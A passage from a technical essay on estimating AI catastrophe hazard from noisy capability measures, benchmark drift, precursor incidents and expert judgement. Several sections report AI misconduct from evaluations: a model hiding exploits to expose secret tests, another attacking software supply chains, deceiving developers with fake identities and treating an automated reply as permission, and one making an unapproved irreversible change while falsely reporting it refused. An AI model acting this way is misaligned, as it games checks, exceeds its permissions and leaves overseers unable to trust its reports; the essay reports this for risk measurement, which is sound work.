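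These factors apply when a system enters service. Each month without an event makes it less likely that the system is at the dangerous end of its interval, so the expected hazard falls, as the last condition in Prentice's formula implies.

Two systems with identical readings can have different hazards. Suppose an old system and a new one have the same measured horizon, with independent errors and the same uncertainty as Mythos Preview's measured horizon. If the hazard is proportional to the square of the horizon, the new system's hazard is on average 2.5 times the old one's, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is more than 9 times as high. A thousand years without an event put an upper bound of 0.003 a year on the old system's hazard rate, whatever its true capability. Applying the same bound to the new system ignores the error in both readings.

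### Noise in the longest tasks

Measurement error also grows at the frontier. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines its sources, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because it was then closest to the end of the suite. The choice of tasks matters most. When METR excluded the public tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few long research tasks on which it did especially well caused almost all of the drop. METR suspects that the drop reflects how noisy the estimates are, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

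Under the fitted curve, a strong model almost never fails very short tasks, so a few such failures flatten the curve and raise the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at everything under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change only improved its results.

METR also compared different people's times on the same task. About 80 percent of individual times were within a factor of three of the estimated true length, and 80 percent of the expert estimates METR used were within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated, since a positive error makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models, so their error includes bias as well as noise.

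### Readings that only set a minimum

METR's figure for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is a censored covariate, which here means that we know only a lower bound on its value. A specific figure above 16 hours from the same suite deserves similar caution.

A minimum estimate of capability is still useful for a past system. If the hazard never falls as capability rises, the system's clean record puts an upper bound on the hazard at capability levels of 16 hours and below. For a new system, a minimum gives no upper bound on the hazard, and neither does a near-perfect test score.

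When a test shows only that a new system's horizon is above 16 hours, entering 16 hours as an exact value understates the expected hazard. The modeller should average the hazard over the horizons above 16 hours, which requires an assumption about how likely each one is. Suppose the modeller's distribution before the test was log-normal, with a median of 16 hours and σ = 0.5. Once the test rules out the lower half, the expected hazard is 1.6 times its value at 16 hours if β = 1 and 2.8 times if β = 2. With σ = 1, the factors are 2.8 and 14. The modeller can't tell from the censored reading which σ is right, and has to rely on the earlier trend or on another capability measure.

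Dropping censored readings is worse because it removes the strongest systems. Adding longer tasks is the better solution. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that increasing the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, made the estimates for recent models significantly more precise.

### Correcting the readings

Regression calibration replaces each reading with the best estimate of the true value given that reading. In the simplest case, this is the same as dividing the estimated slope by ρ. Researchers can estimate ρ by measuring some subjects accurately, or by measuring them twice and regressing the second reading on the first. *Metabolic Factors Associated with Risk of Renal Cell Carcinoma* reports a ρ of 0.90 for body mass index but only 0.28 for the logarithm of blood glucose, based on repeat examinations of 133,820 people. With a ρ of 0.28, an estimated hazard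 multiplier of 1.2 becomes 1.9 after correction.

Correcting for measurement error cannot recover the precision lost to noise. Li and Ryan use data on 423 middle-aged men, 85 of whom developed heart disease. Correcting for error in blood pressure raised the slope from 1.44 to between 1.69 and 1.76, depending on the method, but the standard error also rose, from 0.30 to about 0.36.

For AI systems, a test with different tasks is the equivalent of a second examination. Any fault in a task affects all of METR's repeated runs of it, so treating those runs as fully independent readings would make ρ too high and the correction too small. A modeller could instead split the suite into two halves, estimate each system's capability from each half and compare the results. The halves would still share a harness, and Keogh and White show that repeated readings alone cannot reveal errors they share. They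 recommend testing a range of assumptions about such errors.

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) adds extra noise to the data in stages, records how the result changes, and extends the trend back to estimate the result with no noise. METR used it to estimate how errors in task lengths affect the horizon. At each noise level, METR created 200 altered data sets and refitted its curve to each. The results suggested that correcting the lengths would reduce the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60 percent.

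Much of that uncertainty comes from extending the trend beyond the data. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.7, doubling the noise variance reduces the estimated slope from 0.70β to 0.54β. Extending an exponential curve through those two points back to zero noise gives 0.91β, which is closer to β but still too low.

Joint modelling estimates the measurement error and the hazard together. Shaw, Gustafson and colleagues, in *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*, include likelihood and Bayesian versions among the more complex methods. For a system with reading x and E years of exposure, the probability of the data is

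∫ f(z) · p(x | z) · λ(z)^d · exp(−λ(z)E) dz

where f(z) is the distribution of true capability, p(x | z) describes the measurement error, and d is 1 if an event ended the exposure and 0 otherwise. A censored reading fits in easily, because p becomes the probability that the test reports "at least 16 hours". The model can also give each system its own error variance. But someone has to specify f and p, and public data may say little about them. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one commenter noted that the public data give only one data point per task, so the results of modelling this noise would be "very prior-driven".

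### What still works without events

None of these methods can correct the slope when there are no catastrophes from which to estimate it, but they can still improve the capability readings. METR's SIMEX analysis, for example, needed only task results and the variation in human times. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that regression calibration and SIMEX can both work with an assumed error variance when there is no more accurate measure to compare with, so a modeller can try several values.

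If the slope comes from expert judgement, the modeller has to know whether the experts meant true capability or the readings. A slope for true capability should be used with calibrated readings and the allowance for uncertainty. If the slope was instead estimated from less severe incidents and noisy readings, the noise has already flattened it, and the modeller needs to correct it before applying it to a more accurate measure.

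Regression calibration moves each reading towards an average. The average of older, weaker systems is too low for a new frontier system, so the trend's forecast for its release date is a more reasonable target. If the reading is 22 hours and the forecast is 14, with equal uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, the combined estimate is about 17.5 hours. But if the new system really is a jump beyond the trend, this adjustment hides part of the jump.

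A joint model can combine a record with no events with assumptions about the slope β, but its answer depends heavily on what the modeller assumes about λ0, the hazard rate at a one-hour horizon. Suppose β = 1 and β = 2 are equally likely at first, and a system with a known ten-hour horizon runs for 100 years without an event. If λ0 is 0.0001 a year, the probability that β = 2 falls from 50 to 29 percent. If λ0 is 0.000001 a year, it falls only to 49.8 percent.

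## What happens when a measure changes its meaning over time?

Random error differs from one reading to the next, so repeated testing reduces it. Proxy drift is a change over time in the relation between a measure and the underlying capability, and it affects all readings from the same period. Suppose a system with underlying capability z, tested at time t, gets an average reading of

x = a(t) + b(t)z

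where a(t) is the reading at z = 0 and b(t) is the number of points that each unit of capability adds. A modeller who still uses the values a0 and b0 from an earlier year will infer a capability of (x − a0)/b0. That estimate differs from z by

[a(t) − a0 + (b(t) − b0)z] / b0

plus a random part. If s is the standard deviation of a single run's error, the random part has a standard deviation of s/(b0√n) after n runs. More runs shrink only this part.

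For example, take a test with a0 = 40 and b0 = 6, so that a score of 70 means z = 5. Its designers then replace the easiest questions, which lowers a(t) to 22, and a score of 70 now means z = 8. If s is 12 points, a hundred runs give a modeller who still uses a0 a 95 percent interval from 4.6 to 5.4, which is narrow but far from the true value of 8.

Data on incidents would not expose the drift either. If the true hazard is λ0 · exp(βz), then in terms of the reading

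ln λ = ln λ0 − βa(t)/b(t) + (β/b(t)) · x

A fall in a(t) looks exactly like a rise in the baseline hazard, which could also come from weaker safeguards.

### Falsely familiar and falsely new

A reading x corresponds to a capability of (x − a(t))/b(t). If a(t) or b(t) falls, the same reading corresponds to more capability, and new systems look more similar to earlier ones than they are, as in the earlier example of 600 clean system-years. Training compute drifts in this direction as methods improve, because the same amount of compute then produces more capability.

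If a(t) or b(t) rises, new systems look more advanced than they are. On the test above, a rise in a(t) from 40 to 52 would give a system with z = 5 a score of 82, which the modeller would read as z = 7. The modeller might then discard a safety record that does apply.

Inflation has the opposite effect when the older systems benefited from it. Suppose an old model scored 80 percent because the answers had leaked into its training data, and would have scored 50 percent without the leak. A new model scores 75 percent with no leaked answers, which seems to be within the range of past experience. If the hazard triples with each unit of log-odds, the new model's hazard is 3.3 times the old one's, but the modeller estimates it at 0.73 times. The error depends on the difference in inflation between the two models, so equal inflation in both would cause no error.

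### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software faults mentioned earlier, has both leaks and errors. The problems come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the human-written fix word for word.

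OpenAI also asked engineers to audit 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Many of the tests required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the problem description never mentioned. Those 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the full set, so a perfect programmer without inside knowledge might score only about 84 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about 6 percentage points. For one of these, its reasoning showed that it had memorized the release notes describing the unstated requirement.

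Faulty tests lower scores and leaks raise them, and the net effect can differ between models. A modeller can't correct for this because OpenAI gives no estimate of how much each model gained from leaks.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score 73 percent by the first count and 66 percent by the second. Broken tasks therefore contributed at least about 8 points of the top score by the first count and 14 by the second. Some broken tasks have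 tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes. Leaks were rarer than on the older benchmark, and no model could recite a complete fix.

### Corrections that move the scale

Repairing a benchmark also changes what its scores mean. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 percent of the FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The same model could now get a different score.

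For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI rescales the older results so that the highest achievable score becomes 100 percent, according to its *Included benchmarks*. The error rate in FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 was 43 percent, so an old score of 30 percent becomes 30/0.57, or about 53 percent. On a benchmark with the slope of ARC-AGI, that difference would be about 4.5 ECI points. The correction assumes that models earned no marks on the faulty problems, and that those problems were otherwise about as hard as the rest. Rerunning the models avoids both assumptions, so Epoch AI uses the new score wherever it has one. It has rerun a selection of notable models, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

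ECI has changed scale. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and now scores 150. A modeller can absorb that change in β, but shifts caused by re-estimation are harder to notice. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a model's ECI can shift even when it has no new results, as Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in one edition and 169 in a later one, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. If the hazard doubles every five points, the later edition gives Fable 5.2 twice Astra's hazard. A modeller who used the later score for Fable 5.2 but kept the old one for Astra would calculate about three times Astra's hazard.

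After each fit, Epoch AI uses its two reference models to convert the raw capabilities, C, to the published scale:

ECI = 130 + 20 · (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The formula uses the gap between these two models as the unit for scoring all the others. If new data reduced the estimated raw gap by 10 percent and left Fable 5.2's raw lead over GPT-5 unchanged, Fable 5.2 would rise from 174 to 176.7. The two reference values would stay the same, so readers couldn't detect the change from them. A reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep these values as Epoch AI adds benchmarks, although the *FAQ* allows for revisiting them.

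METR's time horizons are now one of the inputs to ECI, so a revision by METR can affect both measures. This also means that the two measures are not independent pieces of evidence when they agree.

### When developers aim at the measure

A measure can lose its meaning without any leak or error. Suppose a month of general research raises both a system's capability and its test score by one unit, while a month of practising the test's format raises the score by two units and doesn't change capability. As long as nobody practises, the score tracks capability. If developers then divide six months equally between the two, the score rises by nine units and capability by three. If the hazard doubles with each unit of capability, a modeller who treats the score as capability would estimate a 512-fold increase instead of an eightfold one. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure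 becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

If regulators impose burdensome duties above a certain score, developers also gain a reason to keep the score low while the system's other abilities improve. The same score then indicates more capability than it used to. This is the more dangerous direction of change, because a hazard model that uses the score would underestimate risk. A regulator who uses a measure both to estimate risk and to trigger duties should therefore expect its meaning to drift.

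A system can also pursue the score directly. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

### Models that improve after release

Drift can also occur when the system changes but the test does not. A developer may release a model, test it once and later add better tools or a better harness. The underlying capability z then rises while the recorded value x stays fixed.

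Suppose a model has a two-hour time horizon at release and runs for 400 system-years without an incident, which gives a zero-failure bound of 0.0075 a year. New tools then double its horizon to four hours. If the hazard is proportional to the square of the horizon, the bound rises to 0.03 a year, but a modeller who still uses the two-hour horizon would report 0.0075.

If the upgraded model runs for another 600 clean years, the outdated value causes a second error. All 1,000 years count as experience with a two-hour horizon, so the next system, with a four-hour horizon, looks unprecedented. The modeller can avoid both errors by splitting the record at each upgrade and giving each part its own capability value. If the hazard rate is λ1 for E1 years and λ2 for the next E2 years, the probability of a clean record is exp(−λ1E1 − λ2E2). This requires testing the model again after every major upgrade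 and recording when customers received the upgrade.

Scores can also change because the test's operator upgraded the software that runs it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a significant upgrade to Epoch AI's harness for that benchmark in February 2026. If a newer model scores higher after that date, the difference may come from the harness, unless Epoch AI also reran the older model with the upgraded version.

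### Linking an old scale to a new one

Exam boards face a similar problem every year. If the average mark rises, either the students are better or the paper is easier. The condition for comparing marks directly is measurement invariance, which requires the relation between ability and readings to stay the same over time:

p(x | z, t) = p(x | z)

Once someone knows a system's true capability, the test date should not help them predict its score. The same condition can apply to groups of test-takers instead of dates. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so a single difficulty scale cannot work for both.

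When invariance fails, testers need a link between the two scales. One method uses anchor items, questions that appear in both the old and new tests. If the new group does better on the anchors, its members are probably more able. If it does equally well on the anchors but worse on the rest, the new questions are harder. Testers also drop any anchor that has become much easier relative to the others, because that suggests the question has leaked.

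That check fails if all the anchor tasks leak together. Suppose new models would solve 60 percent of the anchor tasks without leaks but solve 80 percent because of them, and they solve 50 percent of the new tasks. The gap in log-odds between the two sets would be 0.41 without leaks, but the observed gap is 1.39. The link therefore makes the new tasks look 0.98 units harder than they are, which inflates the capability estimate of every later model tested on them.

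The other method gives both tests to the same test-takers. Students may learn from the first test, but a model with fixed weights doesn't. Running old systems on a new test is therefore an unusually clean way to link AI benchmarks.

METR's revision of January 2026 provides material for both methods. METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, revised 53 and added 73, which left 102 unchanged. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) to 320. Suppose the two scales follow the relation

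ln(new) = A + B · ln(old)

Here A is a shift, which multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and B is a stretch, which changes the ratios between horizons. The Opus 4.5 result gives

5.77 = A + 5.67B

This is one equation with two unknowns. If B is 1, then A is 0.10 and every old horizon should rise by 11 percent. But A = −0.66 and B = 1.13 fit Opus 4.5 just as well. Choosing between the two pairs requires a second model, and only the second pair also fits the early GPT-4. The table compares the horizons given by both links with those METR measured, in minutes.

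| Model | Old suite | Shift only, from Opus 4.5 | Shift and stretch, from Opus 4.5 and GPT-4 | New suite, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 62 | 50 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 104 | 89 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 153 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 320 | 320 |

The shift gets both the direction and the size of GPT-4's change wrong. Two anchors are just enough to calculate A and B, with none left over to check them, and their line misses GPT-5 by a wide margin. The best-fitting line through all seven models for which METR lists both values has a B of about 1.26, but it predicts 439 minutes for Opus 4.5. Some of this scatter is random error, since METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 on the new suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

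If B is 1.26, a hazard model fitted on the old suite needs a new slope for the new one. A hazard that doubled with each doubling of the old horizon would rise by a factor of only 1.73 with each doubling of the new one. The revision also changed the apparent pace of progress. Horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old suite (a factor of 4.6 a year) and every 131 days on the new one (a factor of 6.9 a year). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

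METR's changes to the software and the tasks partly cancelled each other for Opus 4.5. Moving to Inspect lowered its horizon on the old tasks from 289 to 270 minutes, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria than in Inspect, while the other three models compared showed no clear difference. A single correction for the software would therefore be wrong for some models.

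In March 2026 METR removed a penalty on steep success curves that it had mistakenly included in its statistical fit. The penalty had made all the curves too shallow. According to METR, it tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, so it too had stretched the scale. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.5 was then at 293 minutes, only four more than its original value, so anyone comparing only the first and last figures would miss both revisions.

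### When the old models are gone

METR could apply the March correction to stored results, but changing the tasks requires access to the models. In January METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them on the old suite. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. METR used the old software to test an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks just before OpenAI retired both models.

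When nobody can rerun a model, a modeller has to convert its old value using a link from other models. GPT-3.5's horizon of about 30 seconds is shorter than that of any model in METR's comparison. The shift-only link converts it to 33 seconds, and the line through seven models converts it to 9 seconds. That difference matters little for such a weak system, but the same uncertainty would matter for a strong model with thousands of clean system-years, because the link would determine whether those years count as evidence about a new system.

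If two editions of a test share neither models nor unchanged tasks, their scores alone can't determine A or B. A modeller can then link the editions only through a third measure that covers both groups of models, such as training compute or ECI, and that measure may have drifted too. Such gaps are more likely when tests change often. METR's capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 used five tasks (METR, 2026), and Kinniment and colleagues introduced a different suite in November. Modellers will need another link to compare older horizons with the new ones.

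Developers could prevent some of these gaps by giving evaluators permanent access to a few retired models, chosen to span the scale. Evaluators would also have to preserve the harnesses, because changing a harness effectively changes the model. Open-weight models can serve as anchors without anyone's permission, because developers cannot withdraw downloaded copies. But they trail the frontier by several months, so they cannot anchor the top of the scale, where a new system's value is most uncertain.

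## How can a modeller choose when there are few or no catastrophes to fit?

A modeller can measure capability consistently over time and still have chosen the wrong measure. A statistician would normally fit a model with each candidate covariate and see which one explains the events best. With no catastrophes, every candidate does equally well, because a hazard rate of zero fits the record perfectly whether the covariate is training compute or something unrelated to risk.

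The 2025 backtest could rank four measures only because it predicted benchmark scores, which are plentiful. To rank measures by their relation to harm, a modeller needs a substitute for data on catastrophes. The main substitutes are lesser incidents and expert judgement.

### Learning from lesser incidents

A precursor event is a lesser incident of a kind that could come before a catastrophe, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer it had no permission to touch. Precursors are common enough to count, so a modeller can use them to tell good covariates from bad ones. Suppose three systems each run for 100 years and have 2, 4 and 8 incidents. Measure A scores the systems 0, 1 and 2, and measure B scores them 0, 2 and 1. A hazard that doubles with each unit of A fits the counts exactly. The counts are about six times as probable under A as under B, even with the best-fitting slope for B.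 With twice as many incidents in the same proportions, they would be about 35 times as probable.

That comparison finds the better covariate for precursors. Applying the result to catastrophes takes a further assumption. Let c(x) be the share of precursor events that turn into catastrophes, so that

λ_cat(x) = c(x) · λ_pre(x)

If c is constant, both hazards have the same slope. If c grows as e^(γx), the slope for catastrophes is β + γ, where β is the slope for precursors. A modeller cannot estimate γ from precursor counts alone. β can be positive or negative, depending on which incidents the modeller counts.

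### Two studies with opposite signs

In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity.

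The percentages are consistent with 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol. If those were the counts, Astra's rate would be 4.7 times Sol's, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.4 to 15. Any measure that ranks Astra above Sol, and Sol above GPT-5.5, gets a positive slope from these figures.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, August 2026) points to the opposite conclusion. Khurdi gave nine models 20 office tasks in a simulated business system, with 8 to 32 runs per task. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state and recorded damage if the model had made an irreversible change outside its task. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, caused damage on 7 of the 20 tasks, while the four most capable models each caused damage on one.

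Khurdi calls this an observed pattern, not a causal effect, because the models also differ in family and training. The measure of capability was rough (parameter count and release tier), and the models in the middle of the ranking hardly differed. The strongest models had more runs than most, which should have given them more chances to cause damage, so the difference in runs doesn't explain the trend.

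The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests had no model in common and measured different harms. Much of Khurdi's damage looks like careless work. In one run, a mid-sized model reassigned 189 customer cases that it had no reason to touch. Models make fewer such mistakes as they improve. A supply-chain attack is a long project that a weak model would fail to finish even if it tried. Suppose that mistakes halve with each unit of capability and attacks double:

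| Capability | Harmful mistakes per 1,000 system-years | Attacks per 1,000 system-years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 | 64 | 65 |

A modeller with data only up to level 3 who counts all harms together would see the total fall by three quarters. Extending that trend gives about 4 harms at level 6, but the true figure is 65. Counting mistakes and attacks separately would give both slopes correctly. The modeller then has more reason to use the slope for attacks if the worry is AI systems evading human control, and the slope for mistakes if it is an agent accidentally disabling a power grid.

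### Skill, willingness and what gets counted

The rise from Sol to Astra could reflect skill, willingness or both. GPT-5.5's results are some evidence that skill isn't the whole explanation. When told to attack, it took over the entire simulated network in The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI, yet it completed no unsanctioned attack. However, deceiving software developers takes different skills from moving through a network, and GPT-5.5 may still have lacked some of the skills needed for deception.

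Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so part of the difference between Astra and these models may depend on the content of that reply. AISI thinks the main limitation is that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a simulation.

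Another comparison of the same two models gives the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra's behaviour drew 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for Sol. If both did the same number of tasks, Astra's rate was a little under half of Sol's. But Astra still searched for login credentials more often than Sol in that simulation. Data from two models can't establish a slope, because a single change in training could explain the difference. It can only rule out the assumption that all precursor events rise and fall together.

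How damage is detected can also reverse a comparison between models. One of Khurdi's tasks required approval from a review board before an irreversible change. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made the change without approval in 12 of 16 runs and each time reported that it had refused. Claude Opus 4.6 made the change openly, without approval, in 5 of 32 runs. The damage rates in the database are therefore 75 percent for Llama and 16 percent for Opus. A reviewer who relied on the models' own statements would record no damage for Llama, so Opus could look more harmful.

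No task in Khurdi's study produced damage every time, so a few clean runs are weak evidence of safety. If a system causes damage in 16 percent of runs, a single test misses the behaviour 84 percent of the time, and an evaluator needs about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. If evaluators test old systems once and new ones 18 times, the new ones will seem more dangerous even if the rate of damage per run is the same.

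Estimating a rate from real incidents also requires a count of the opportunities for them. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models and found that in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's rate per run would be 8.5 times Sol's if the two models had equal numbers of runs, but nearly the same as Sol's if Mythos 5 had 100 runs and Sol had 12.

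### Incidents compared with use

Incidents across the whole industry provide far more events, but exposure is harder to measure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, attempts to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. Its incident index averages four series: media-reported incidents, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. Its usage index combines numbers of users, messages and tokens with business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100 percent a year and usage by about 350 percent, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to (2/4.5)², or about a fifth of its starting value.

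Over roughly the same period, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 126 to 150. If capability explained the whole fall, the hazard would halve with every ten ECI points, and Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, would have about a fifth of GPT-5's hazard. But safeguards also changed over those years, and Trout and colleagues think users also learned where the technology works reliably.

Trout and colleagues have doubts about the incident index. It mixes harm that occurred, misuse that companies stopped and claims that nobody has proved in court. More spending on detection raises the count, while journalists may lose interest in routine failures. They suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention. They also had only three annual values, and some series had no figure for 2023.

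The direction of the result held up well. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that left out one or two series. The size of the fall is much less certain. Media-reported incidents per dollar of business spending dropped by 91 percent in two years. In the only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold in a year while messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 percent.

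Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain why such counts are hard to interpret. A count reflects the true rate, the amount of use and the chance that somebody reports an incident:

reported incidents = λ · E · r

where r is the share of incidents reported. Dividing by use, E, leaves λ · r. If r had fallen by 80 percent over the two years, λ would not have changed at all.

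Self-driving cars are an exception because California requires companies to report collisions and records the miles driven. Media reports are a poorer source even for cars, with an average delay of 170 days. A newer version of an AI model could replace the one involved in that time, so a modeller who uses the report's date may assign the incident to the wrong capability level.

The rate of severe incidents can also rise while the rate of ordinary ones falls. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst losses are growing, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. In the earlier formula, c(x), the share of incidents that become catastrophes, may be rising. If c(x) rose more than fivefold while incidents per unit of use fell by 80 percent, the catastrophe hazard per unit of use would rise.

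Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical methods alone are not enough to judge risk from today's incident data. They recommend that expert panels use the data to decide whether a type of harm is, for example, rare, rapidly expanding or under control.

### Asking experts what a score means

Experts can also estimate the missing slope directly. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale with the hacking benchmark Cybench in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They described a criminal group attacking a large company and asked experts how likely the group was to create and deploy working malware, one step in the attack. Forecasters in a separate study had put that chance at 25 percent if the group had no help from a language model.

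They chose five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success using a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Each expert wrote down a first estimate, discussed it in one of two discussion groups, and then gave a final estimate, which did not have to match the others'.

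The answers implied that models available at the time raised the chance from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent. A model that could solve every task on Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. If the other steps stayed the same, such a model would multiply the hazard from this kind of attack by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

The wide range came largely from a disagreement between the two groups of experts. One group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other saw the tasks as isolated puzzles, and so as weak evidence of how much a model would help with the messy work of building real malware. More results from the same benchmark wouldn't settle this, because the experts disagreed about whether it was a good proxy. Murray and colleagues recommend testing directly how much models help attackers, instead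 of adding more puzzles.

The trial was too small to give a reliable slope. Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two who misunderstood what was asked. The others had 15 minutes per task, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Longer tasks didn't always get higher estimates. One expert gave 45 percent for a 42-minute task but 40 percent for a two-hour one, which seemed more tedious than difficult.

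An exponential hazard also doesn't suit the chance of success at a single step of an attack. A 25 percent chance can at most quadruple, however capable the model becomes, so larger increases in risk have to come from other parts of the attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore models each scenario as a whole. It estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack, first without AI and then with a model at a given benchmark score. Experts give a range for each quantity, and a computer draws many random values from these ranges to estimate the spread of possible total damage.

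For example, suppose that 10 groups each make 4 attempts a year, and that the chances of success at three successive steps are 50, 25 and 20 percent. That gives one successful attack a year. Raising the middle chance to between 40 and 65 percent gives 1.6 to 2.6 attacks. If the number of groups and the attempts per group also double, the total becomes 6.4 to 10.4. A benchmark score might predict the success rate well and still miss most of the increase.

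Disagreements also compound across steps. If a model raised the chance at each of three steps from 25 percent to 40 percent, the product of the three chances would rise about fourfold. If it raised each to 65 percent, the product would rise nearly 18-fold.

Because experts are scarce, the methodology also includes a trial of language models as estimators, after a check against people. The methodology's predictions are specific enough to test later. If experts predict a tenfold rise in damage from AI-assisted hacking and yearly losses hardly change, they have a reason to revise the mapping. This test works for frequent crimes, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, experts would again have to judge which lesser events are relevant.

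### One measure or several

The disagreement over Cybench is a reason not to rely on one measure. Murray and colleagues recommend combining evaluations whose weaknesses are independent, so that one may catch what another misses. But each added measure also makes it more likely that an ordinary system will look unusual on at least one of them.

Suppose that there are 30 past systems and that a new one is no different from them. On any single measure, its chance of getting the highest score is 1/31. With k independent measures, the chance that it sets at least one record is

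1 − (30/31)^k

The table compares these false alarms with detections. It assumes that one new system in ten is unfamiliar and that each measure has a 30 percent chance of detecting an unfamiliar system.

| Independent measures | Ordinary system sets a record | Unfamiliar system detected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% | 51% |
| 4 | 12% | 76% | 41% |
| 20 | 48% | 99.9% | 19% |

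Real measures overlap, so both kinds of alarm would grow more slowly than this. Keeping the false-alarm rate for 20 independent measures at 3 percent just by requiring a record would take about 600 past systems. With fewer, the modeller would have to require a new score to exceed the old record by some margin, which again means deciding how much distance matters.

Combining the measures into an index avoids repeated alarms, but it can hide a real one. Suppose a system is four standard deviations above average on one measure and average on the rest. It would score two standard deviations above the mean on an index that averages four independent measures, but only 0.9 above on one that averages 20, which is unremarkable. An index is therefore better suited to detecting a general rise in ability than a jump in one skill.

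If a modeller uses a separate hazard for each kind of harm, a jump in one skill stays visible and a false alarm affects only one harm. But the modeller then has to estimate all the slopes from the same limited evidence.

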